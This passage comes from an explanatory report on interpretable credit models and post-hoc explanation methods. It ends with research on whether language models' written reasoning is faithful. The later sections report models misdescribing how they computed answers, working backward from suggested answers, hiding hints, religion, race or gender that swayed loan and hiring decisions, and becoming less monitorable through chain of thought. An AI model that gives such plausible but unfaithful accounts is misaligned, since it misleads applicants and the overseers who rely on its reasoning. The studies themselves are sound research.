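Given 100 pairs of borrowers, each with one who defaulted and one who did not, the pretrained model TabPFN-3 would rank about five more pairs correctly than logistic regression. Its advantage over CatBoost was much smaller, and a statistical test gave a 43% probability that the two were practically equivalent. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. Lenders can correct this error, and it matters little if they only want to rank applicants, but it could be serious for a bank estimating how much money it may lose.

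In lending, readable models probably trail black boxes by less than they did in those five pairs. Baesens and colleagues didn't test additive models, which score closer to CatBoost than to linear regression on TabArena. Their logistic regression was also rather weak, because it used the raw values of features such as debt instead of the ranges that credit score developers usually use. For the datasets with the most features, it used mathematical combinations of the original features, which nobody could have read.

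Reading a model can also help people find and correct mistakes in the data, which Rudin considers an important benefit. Benchmarks can't measure it because they test every method on the same fixed dataset. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms came within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. She got much larger improvements by reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them.

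The pretrained models do not win everywhere, either. Prior Labs found that carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best when models learned from older data and were tested on newer data, as in lending, although TabPFN-3.5 had narrowed the gap. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees at predicting diabetes and heart disease but lost to them on two large collections of intensive-care records, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.819 on one and 0.759 against 0.792 on the other. However, the neural networks and boosted trees that beat the pretrained models were not readable either.

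Developers can also use a black box to improve a readable model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses pretrained models to find which features matter in combination, then adds those combinations to an additive model, which reduces the gap. On one collection of datasets with numerical outcomes, the EBM outperformed XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees.

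### Pictures, long models and patients

All of this assumes features that mean something to people, such as income. A single pixel of an X-ray means nothing to a reader, so a point score over pixels would be useless even if it were short. Rudin therefore defines readability differently for images. She and her colleagues built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. One labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows, and it bases the label on a weighted sum of those resemblances. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. They are only partly interpretable in this report's sense, because a deep network still computes how alike two patches of feathers are, and nobody can follow that step.

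Even with meaningful features, a model that is readable in principle can be far too long to read in practice. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the maps an EBM draws for pairs of features are often so jagged that a practitioner can't interpret them or check them against what experts know. Koike's alternative restricts each map to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with them. This is encouraging, but it also means that some of the EBM's accuracy in the table may come from details that no person could use.

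Leblanc adds that reading a model is not enough to establish that it is fair. A lender's formula might use postcodes but not ethnicity. Anyone reading the formula can see how many points a postcode is worth, but they need statistics about the people who live there to tell whether the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity.

The philosopher Alex London makes a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Medicine has long used treatments that work for reasons nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it helps. Plausible theories have also often led doctors to give treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that carefully testing whether a system is accurate and reliable at a particular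 task protects patients better than insisting on a readable model. If the readable model is less accurate, using it could lead to more deaths.

Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time but can't explain its diagnoses, and a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time but can explain hers. They expect most people to hesitate to trust the tool. On London's view, a patient who chose the doctor because she can explain her diagnoses would be making a mistake, provided that the tool's error rate is still 2% in the clinic where it will be used.

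The pneumonia case shows why that condition matters. The models predicted deaths accurately under the care hospitals were already giving, but would have failed once hospitals changed that care in response to the predictions. London could rightly reply that this calls for a better test, such as a trial in which doctors act on the predictions and researchers count the deaths. But such trials are slow and put patients at risk, and someone who reads the asthma graph can find the problem beforehand. London's argument is strong when the readable model is clearly less accurate and researchers have tested the black box in actual use, but it gives no reason to prefer a black box when a readable model is just as accurate.

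Rudin proposes a rule that would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also suggests a milder rule that would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The first rule would probably not stop a lender from buying TabPFN today, since the lender could point to its higher AUC. The second would require the lender to fit a good additive model to its own loans and publish the difference in accuracy. Baesens and colleagues did not include this comparison in their test of 33 methods.

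## How are black-box decisions explained afterwards, and can the explanations be believed?

A lender that buys the more accurate black box still has to tell refused applicants why it refused them. It needs a post-hoc explanation, and the best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. LIME and SHAP produce feature attributions, which assign each feature a positive or negative contribution to an output. A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the input that would have led to a different decision.

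The main worry about all of them is faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. This is hard to judge for a neural network, because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. The lender's old four-feature formula is a better first test, since anyone can compare an explanation with the sum that produced the applicant's total of 26.

### LIME: a simple formula for one neighbourhood

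Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A black box may be too complicated to describe everywhere, but a simple formula might still imitate it well for cases close to one applicant. LIME finds that formula in four steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the application, each with somewhat different figures.
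2. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the real application.
4. Fit a short weighted sum to the outputs, so that the closest copies count most.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box and z runs over the copies. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the real application and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The last term, Ω(g), is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues simply limited the number of features that g could use. For text, their copies leave out some of the words, and for images they grey out some patches of the picture.

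LIME would find the weights in the lender's formula, such as −10 for each missed payment. A straight-line model has the same slopes everywhere, so the choice of neighbourhood doesn't matter.

The width of the neighbourhood matters when the model is curved. Suppose a neural network subtracts nothing from an applicant's score for debts below 30% of income, one point for each percentage point between 30% and 50%, and nothing more above that. For an applicant at 40%, a narrow neighbourhood gives a slope of −1. A wide neighbourhood that weights every debt level from 0 to 80% equally gives about −0.37, because it includes both flat stretches. Somebody has to choose the width, and the letter to the applicant will probably not mention it.

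The method also generates the copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered it fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged a more basic limit, which is that there may be no faithful straight-line formula if the black box is strongly curved even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well the formula matches the black box on the copies and showing the user the result.

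LIME has been most convincing as a way to find mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a model that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts kept out of training. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who sees this can test LIME's explanation by deleting the word and running the model again.

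### Shapley values: sharing out the difference

LIME's slopes describe how the score would change if the applicant's figures changed a little, not how much each feature contributed to it. To measure those contributions, many developers use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them to machine learning under the name SHAP.

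The calculation starts from a comparison case, called the baseline, and changes its features to the applicant's one at a time. Suppose the baseline is the average applicant, who earns €35,000, has debts equal to 30% of income, has missed 0.5 payments and has six years of credit history. The baseline score is 47. Changing the income to the applicant's €32,000 lowers the score to 44. Changing the debts to 40% lowers it to 39, the missed payment lowers it to 34, and the shorter credit history lowers it to 26. Each feature's contribution is the resulting change in the score.

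With a simple sum, the order of the changes makes no difference. In a model whose features interact, it does, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features without feature i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

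Lundberg and Lee showed that only this way of dividing the credit meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline. A missing feature must get no credit. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its share must not fall. These rules are sensible, but they don't determine which baseline to use.

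For a weighted sum with independent features, the formula reduces to a feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value. The table shows the results for two baselines, the average applicant and the average of applicants near the pass mark.

| Feature | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Contribution | Applicants near the pass mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
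| Income (thousands of euros) | 32 | 35 | −3 | 33 | −1 |
| Debt (% of income) | 40 | 30 | −5 | 42 | +1 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.3 | −7 |
| Years of credit history | 2 | 6 | −8 | 1.5 | +1 |
| Score | 26 | 47 | −21 | 32 | −6 |

The main reason for the refusal is a short credit history if the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but the missed payment if the comparison is with people who only just passed. In the second comparison, the credit history counts slightly in the applicant's favour. Both explanations are correct, and American credit rules accept either comparison. A letter that gives "short credit history" as the main reason without naming the comparison group omits information the applicant needs.

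Most complicated models can't produce an output when some features are missing, so SHAP has to fill the gaps. It can borrow values from other people in the records, but this can create applicants who could hardly exist, such as someone with two years of credit history and a fifteen-year-old mortgage. Alternatively, it can use only values that are plausible given the features already filled in. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two methods agree only when the features are independent. The second method can also attribute part of the score to a feature that the model ignores. For example, if people in some postcodes earn more, learning an applicant's postcode changes the expected score even when the model never uses postcodes.

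There can also be too many orders to calculate. Four features can be added in 24 orders, but with hundreds of features nobody can go through every order, so programs estimate the average from a sample of them.

### Two rules with the same explanation

Even an exact Shapley value can leave out what the applicant most wants to know. Suppose two lenders check only whether an applicant has debts above a third of income and whether they have missed at least one payment. One lender refuses applicants who meet both conditions, while the other refuses those who meet either. An applicant who meets both is compared with a baseline applicant who meets neither.

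At the lender that refuses only when both conditions are present, adding the first condition changes nothing and adding the second causes the refusal. Each condition comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. At the lender that refuses when either condition is present, the first causes the refusal and the second adds nothing, so each again gets 0.5.

Averaging over the orders therefore gives the two refused applicants identical explanations, even though paying off enough debt would get only one of them the loan. The other would be refused again because of the missed payment.

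### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people act on a decision without having to understand the model. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells them it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

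To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, and y′ is the output the applicant wanted. The first part is large when the altered application misses the target. The second is the distance between the two applications. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target, which leaves an application that gets the loan with as little change as possible.

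For the applicant with 26 points, an income of €36,000 would be enough, and so would debts at 32% of income. Which one is nearer depends on how the lender compares thousands of euros with percentage points. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the middle value:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

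If the typical deviation is €8,000 for income, 10 points for debt and three years for credit history, the extra income has a distance of 4/8 = 0.5. Cutting the debt has a distance of 8/10 = 0.8, and two more years of history have a distance of 2/3, or about 0.67. The program would suggest a higher income. If incomes varied half as much, it would suggest waiting two years. (For missed payments the measure fails if most people have none, because the typical deviation is then zero.)

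Wachter and colleagues hold all the other features constant, which can produce odd advice. The applicant owes €12,800, or 40% of an income of €32,000. With an income of €36,000 and the same ratio, the applicant would owe €14,400, so the advice is in effect to earn more and borrow more. If the debt stays at €12,800, a higher income also lowers the ratio. Earning about €2,500 more is then enough, because the ratio falls to 37%.

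Getting this right requires a causal model of how the features affect each other. Wachter and colleagues decided against one because such models are hard to build and explain, and because people also use counterfactuals to check their records for errors, and errors don't follow cause and effect. If the missed payment was recorded by mistake, correcting the record brings the score to 36 and changes nothing else. This is a fair defence when people are checking records, but a weaker one when the lender offers the counterfactual as advice.

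An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows both the uses and the limits of counterfactual explanations. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a poor measure of the distance between the real and altered data, the search produced impossible earlier grades, such as an average of −1.6. With a better measure, it produced changes to exam scores and, for both Black students among the five examples, also a change of race to white, which exposed the network's dependence on race. The white students' explanations mentioned only the exam, so someone who read only those would not have learned that race affected the predictions. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence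 that race didn't matter.

### Explanations that ignore the model

Researchers can sometimes show that an explanation is wrong without knowing the right one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. One test replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should look different. The other test trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess at new images, so their maps should have changed too.

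Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, two methods that trace signals back from the output to the pixels, produced almost the same maps after the model's weights were randomized. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a neural network. Two simpler methods, GradCAM and the plain gradient, passed the test. The plain gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

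Integrated Gradients adds up such slopes along a path from a baseline to the image. After several blocks of the network had been randomized, a person could still make out the bird in its maps. Someone judging by eye might easily have accepted them, even though they no longer matched the original map in which pixels counted for the bird and which against.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results depend on the task. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps were visibly different from those of a random network. It makes sense that the task matters, since in a photograph of a single bird, an outline of the bird is a plausible map for almost any model. The reply weakens the case against particular methods, but it doesn't refute Adebayo and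 colleagues' main warning that a map can look convincing to a person and have little to do with the network. Passing the tests also doesn't show that a map is accurate, since it may depend on the network and still misdescribe it.

### When explanations disagree

A lender could try several explanation methods and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which two explanations disagreed on whether bankruptcy had counted for or against the refusal.

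Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets: LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods. One dataset described defendants by seven features, and the task was to predict the risk label that COMPAS had given them. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features of several defendants in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the exact rank of fewer than one in ten of the top words. Images produced both very high and very low agreement. LIME and SHAP, working with the same large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Two gradient methods working with single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

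In a separate study, 25 people, about half of them academics, saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. When SHAP was one of the two, they chose it about two-thirds of the time. Some preferred a method because of its theory, because it was newer, or because it is commonly used on tabular data. About a third of the answers favoured the explanation that better matched intuition. Choosing this way is risky because explanations are most valuable when a model has learned something unexpected. A doctor who did so with the pneumonia models would have rejected the explanation that revealed the asthma error.

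Krishna and colleagues' best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners settled disagreements between explanations by personal rules of thumb or didn't know how to settle them. That is 12 of the 14 participants who said they met the problem at work. Only two of the 14 proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

Sarpong and Commey reply that "which explanation is correct?" is usually a badly posed question, because the methods compute different quantities. The lender's formula supports their view. In the formula's original units, LIME's largest number is the 10 points for a missed payment, while SHAP's largest, measured against the average applicant, is the 8 points for credit history, and both are correct. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers, so that readers know which baseline, neighbourhood and other choices produced an attribution.

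This is a good answer to the claim that disagreement proves somebody wrong. But it doesn't much help the loan officer, who has to put one main reason in a letter and may not know which of the quantities the applicant cares about.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model itself so that the explanation methods agree more. This might be worthwhile if it produces a simpler model. But agreement is evidence only when the methods could have disagreed, and a developer who has trained the model to avoid disagreement can no longer use disagreement as a warning.

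### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that an attribution can be no better than random guessing at predicting how a change in a feature would affect the model's output. This matters because applicants are likely to read an attribution as advice. If they are told that debts took five points off their score, they will probably expect reducing those debts to raise it.

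Two networks might both score an applicant five points lower with debts at 40% of income than at 30%, and treat debts separately from the other features. In the first, the score falls steadily between 30% and 40%. In the second, it falls by seven points between 30% and 36%, then rises steadily by two points between 36% and 40%. With a baseline of 30%, SHAP gives debts a contribution of −5 in both cases, because it compares only the scores at 30% and 40%. That doesn't show an applicant at 40% whether a small reduction in debt would help. Cutting debts to 38% would raise their score by one point in the first network and lower it by one point in the second.

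The theorem covers every method with two properties. It must be complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average. It must also be linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the applicant, and any attribution value at all, a moderately flexible class of models contains one that combines the two. Suppose somebody uses the attribution to test whether the score rises or falls with a feature. Then

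specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the test's success rates at recognising each of the two behaviours, for whichever model is hardest. A person who flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, and so does just as well.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They tested whether each method's explanations could be used to predict if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, because they use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained. On images, every method was close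 to random guessing.

These results show a problem with how people use SHAP values, not with how SHAP calculates them. SHAP compares a case with a baseline that may be far from it, and people then use the values for a different purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues found a published example in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for entering cancer trials had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. But a feature with a value of zero can still matter, because it might raise the output over part of the range between the baseline and the case and lower it over the rest.

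All the methods correctly recover the behaviour of straight-line models such as the lender's formula, but that formula needed no separate explanation.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about a black-box model and then running the model many times to answer it. They calculate that, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would show whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray. The test would have no false alarms and a more than 90% chance of detecting a reaction. The number of runs grows very quickly with the number of features, but a lender that wants to know how one applicant's score depends on income can try twenty incomes and plot the results.

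### Correlated features

Debt as a percentage of income falls as income rises, so the two features carry some of the same information. When a developer trains a model twice with different random starting points, one version may rely more on income and the other more on the debt ratio, while both predict repayment equally well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) use these two features as an example in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They write that SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrainings on the same data and the debt ratio first in the other half.

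A computer-checked proof shows that when features are correlated, no ranking of feature importance can describe each model faithfully, stay the same when the developer retrains the model, and put every feature in order. The same study surveyed 77 public datasets and found that in 68% of them the rankings changed with retraining. Its proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average their SHAP values and report a tie between features that the average can't separate.

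The average explanation across the 25 models is a better guide to what the data contain. But one model refused the applicant, and that model may really have relied on income. If it did, its own explanation is the faithful one for a refusal letter, even though it is unstable, because the average also reflects 24 models that had no part in the decision. The instability comes more from the models than from SHAP, and is another result of having a large Rashomon set of equally accurate models. A lender could make the average explanation match its decisions by basing them on the average of the 25 models' scores.

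### How faithful are the methods in practice?

Tests from 2026 suggest that LIME and SHAP usually do better than chance, but how much better varies a lot with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured faithfulness as a rank correlation, on which random attributions would score about 0. For models that predict Californian house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. For models that predict wine quality from 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP scored 0.29 and LIME 0.31.

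*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) used a different measure, on which random attributions scored between 0.56 and 0.65. On one dataset, LIME and SHAP both scored 0.79, compared with 0.58 for random attributions. On another, SHAP scored 0.62, compared with 0.56 for random attributions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The direction of an effect may be harder to get right than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 patterns of activity inside a language model, then artificially changed each pattern to measure its effect. SHAP's values correlated with the size of the effects at 0.26 to 0.28 but had no significant relationship with their direction. Language models are very different from credit-scoring models, so these figures may not carry over.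 But an applicant who learns that income mattered, and is misled about whether it helped or hurt their application, is worse off than one who learns nothing.

These numbers do not show which method is best. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced conflicting results about which method is most faithful, and Krishna and colleagues point out that most real uses have no known correct attribution to compare with. The tests also rely on the developer being honest, but whoever controls a model can make its explanations misleading.

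### What each method can support

Zhong observes that explanation techniques use different evidence and answer different questions. The explanation a lender can truthfully give in a refusal letter therefore depends on the technique it used.

With SHAP, the lender can write, "Compared with the average applicant, your short credit history lowered your score the most." It has to name the comparison group because the sentence may be false for a different group. It should not add that a longer history would help, because a neural network's SHAP attributions are not evidence of that. If the features are strongly correlated, it should also be cautious about emphasizing a small difference between the top two reasons.

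A counterfactual is a narrower statement that is much easier to check: "We would have approved this application with an income of €36,000 and all other figures unchanged." The lender can confirm it by running the model once on the altered application. It applies only to the model used that day, so it is not a promise that the lender will approve the applicant next year. It also gives only one of several routes to approval. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied set of counterfactuals, which would show this applicant that reducing debts would work too. The applicant's ability to contest the refusal also depends on factors other than the explanation.

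LIME is more useful to the lender's engineers than to its applicants. Its slopes describe the effects of small changes better than SHAP values do, but they depend on the neighbourhood and sample used to compute them, and an applicant can't check either. An engineer can test a surprising slope by changing that feature in a few hundred applications and seeing how the network's output changes.

No single explanation can show that the lender ignored a particular feature. If the network had learned to count a foreign place of birth as a risk, an applicant's SHAP value for that feature could still be close to zero, and their counterfactual could mention only income. Wachter and colleagues expect that large-scale statistical analysis is the best way to uncover this kind of bias. The lender could start by running thousands of past applications through the network twice, changing only the place of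 birth, and counting how many decisions change. It would then need to compare how often the network wrongly refuses immigrants with how often it wrongly refuses others, because features such as a short credit history can stand in for a foreign place of birth.

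## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

The black boxes discussed so far turn a fixed list of features into a score. A lender can instead give the whole application, including bank statements, to a language model, which is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model writes a decision and, on request, reasons for it. Recruitment companies have begun to use language models to screen résumés in the same way.

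With a language model, any phrase in the file can affect the decision, including phrases nobody would have listed as features. The network also writes an explanation of its decision, so the lender no longer needs a separate method such as SHAP to get one. The applicant with 26 points might read, "Your debts are high for your income and your credit history is short." Both statements are correct, but the network could have produced them whether or not the debts led to the refusal.

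*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a model misdescribing how it did arithmetic. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the network's internal activity showed a different method. One part of the network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another calculated that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition separately from learning to add, and that its descriptions imitate those that people write.

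### Reasoning before the answer

An explanation that a language model writes after it has answered can't have influenced the answer. Reasoning written before the answer is more promising, because the network takes in its own earlier words as it produces later ones, so the reasoning can affect the result. Developers now train many language models to write out this kind of reasoning as a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought.

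A model's written reasoning can still misdescribe how it reached its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways this happens. The network may have already computed an answer, so that the text only justifies it. Writing may help the network calculate even though the words don't describe the calculation. Or the choice of words may carry information that a human reader can't see.

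Lindsey and colleagues found an example of the first. They asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's written solution gave the cosine as 0.8, which the network had produced by dividing the suggested answer, 4, by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps changed to lead to those. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 64, the network did calculate 8, and suggesting different answers didn't change it. A reader who saw only the text might not have noticed any difference between the two solutions.

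### Testing with planted hints

Nobody fully knows why a language model gives a particular answer, but researchers can set up a test that reveals part of the reason. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), their hints included answers from supposed authorities and example questions whose correct answers were placed in a pattern. The hints changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models that write long chains of thought, using six kinds of hint. When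 a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an applicant can't assume that a detailed explanation is complete.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share of explanations that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A keyword search found a mention in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. This is a problem for applicants, who are more likely to receive the final answer than the reasoning. The exact percentages deserve some caution because three ways of scoring the same cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

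Mentioning a hint is also a low standard. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter one. They checked whether a model stated in its reasoning that it was adapting its answer to the user's preferences. They gave 15 models signs of a user's political or other views, either in the user's message or in a document the model had supposedly retrieved. Every model stated the adaptation less often when the signs came from a document, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and also less often when it had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between messages and documents by at most 7 points. A lender's system that can search a loan officer's emails might therefore pick up the officer's attitudes without recording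 this in its reasoning.

Tests with planted hints work only if the model falls for them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that better models do so less and less, until the test has little left to measure. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without planted hints. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, though not perfectly so.

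Most of the evidence about the newest models comes from the companies that make them. Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI disclosed that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was substantially less useful for monitoring than earlier models' reasoning, and in some situations less faithful. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less in its more powerful models. The percentages from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to current models, which may be better or worse.

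### Loans and job applications

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, as well as on hiring and university admissions. A separate language model read a few applications and suggested factors that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion or how formally they wrote. For each factor, the researchers made two versions of each application that differed only in that factor, and compared the decisions. They counted a factor as an unmentioned influence if it shifted approvals by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

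Every model had at least one such influence. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one version on the grounds that the debts were too high for the income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and two favoured people who wrote formally.

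An applicant who received either explanation could check the debt figure and find it correct. The explanation would still be misleading, because the same figure hadn't prevented an approval.

These effects are small, and changing the religion would have made no difference for most applicants. Some of the altered applications may also have differed in unintended ways, although the researchers discarded 42% of the suggested factors to reduce this problem. However, their standard for a mention was generous, because it counted a statement that something was *not* a factor. Grok 4.1 Fast, the model that mentioned race and gender most often, described them in loan cases as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". That would count as a mention even if the applicant's race had changed the decision.

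In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés under different names, along with details about the employer and an instruction not to discriminate. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male ones. For 63 résumés, changing the apparent race or gender reversed the decision, but the model's reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

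An employer that uses language models in hiring has to repeat its bias tests after each upgrade, because the next model may not have the same bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models and found that the racial gap had changed direction over time. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured White candidates by 2.12 points, one from 2024 favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 had no significant gap.

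### What written reasons are good for

Karvonen and Marks suspect that written reasoning is especially unreliable in résumé screening, because it is easy to find a respectable reason for either decision. When a model has to work through steps to reach an answer, the written steps may describe its process more accurately. A lender might therefore trust a model's written calculation of an applicant's income from twelve bank statements more than its paragraph on whether the applicant seems reliable, and the lender can also repeat the calculation.

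Mayne and colleagues offer broader grounds for optimism. They reason that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models make predictions about people, such as whether an employee would soon leave or whether someone earned more than $50,000, and explain each one. Other language models then tried to guess what the first model would predict for a person who differed in one or two features, with and without its explanation. The measure of success was

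gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, which is the share of errors the explanation removed.

The 18 models' explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the guessers' errors. They helped 2 to 4 percentage points more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This small difference suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about its own workings that an outsider would miss. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every guesser to the wrong prediction. In the income task, this happened more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race or sex. Many bad explanations may therefore come from the difficulty of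 describing a complicated judgement.

This is consistent with the loan experiments. A model that usually rejects people with heavy debts, and explains that it does so, will be fairly predictable even if religion changes a few decisions in every hundred. Its explanations would score well on Mayne and colleagues' measure but still mislead the few applicants whose religion changed the decision.

### Looking inside the network

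Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the network itself instead of relying on the model's words. One of Lindsey and colleagues' cases resembles reading an application. They told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances".

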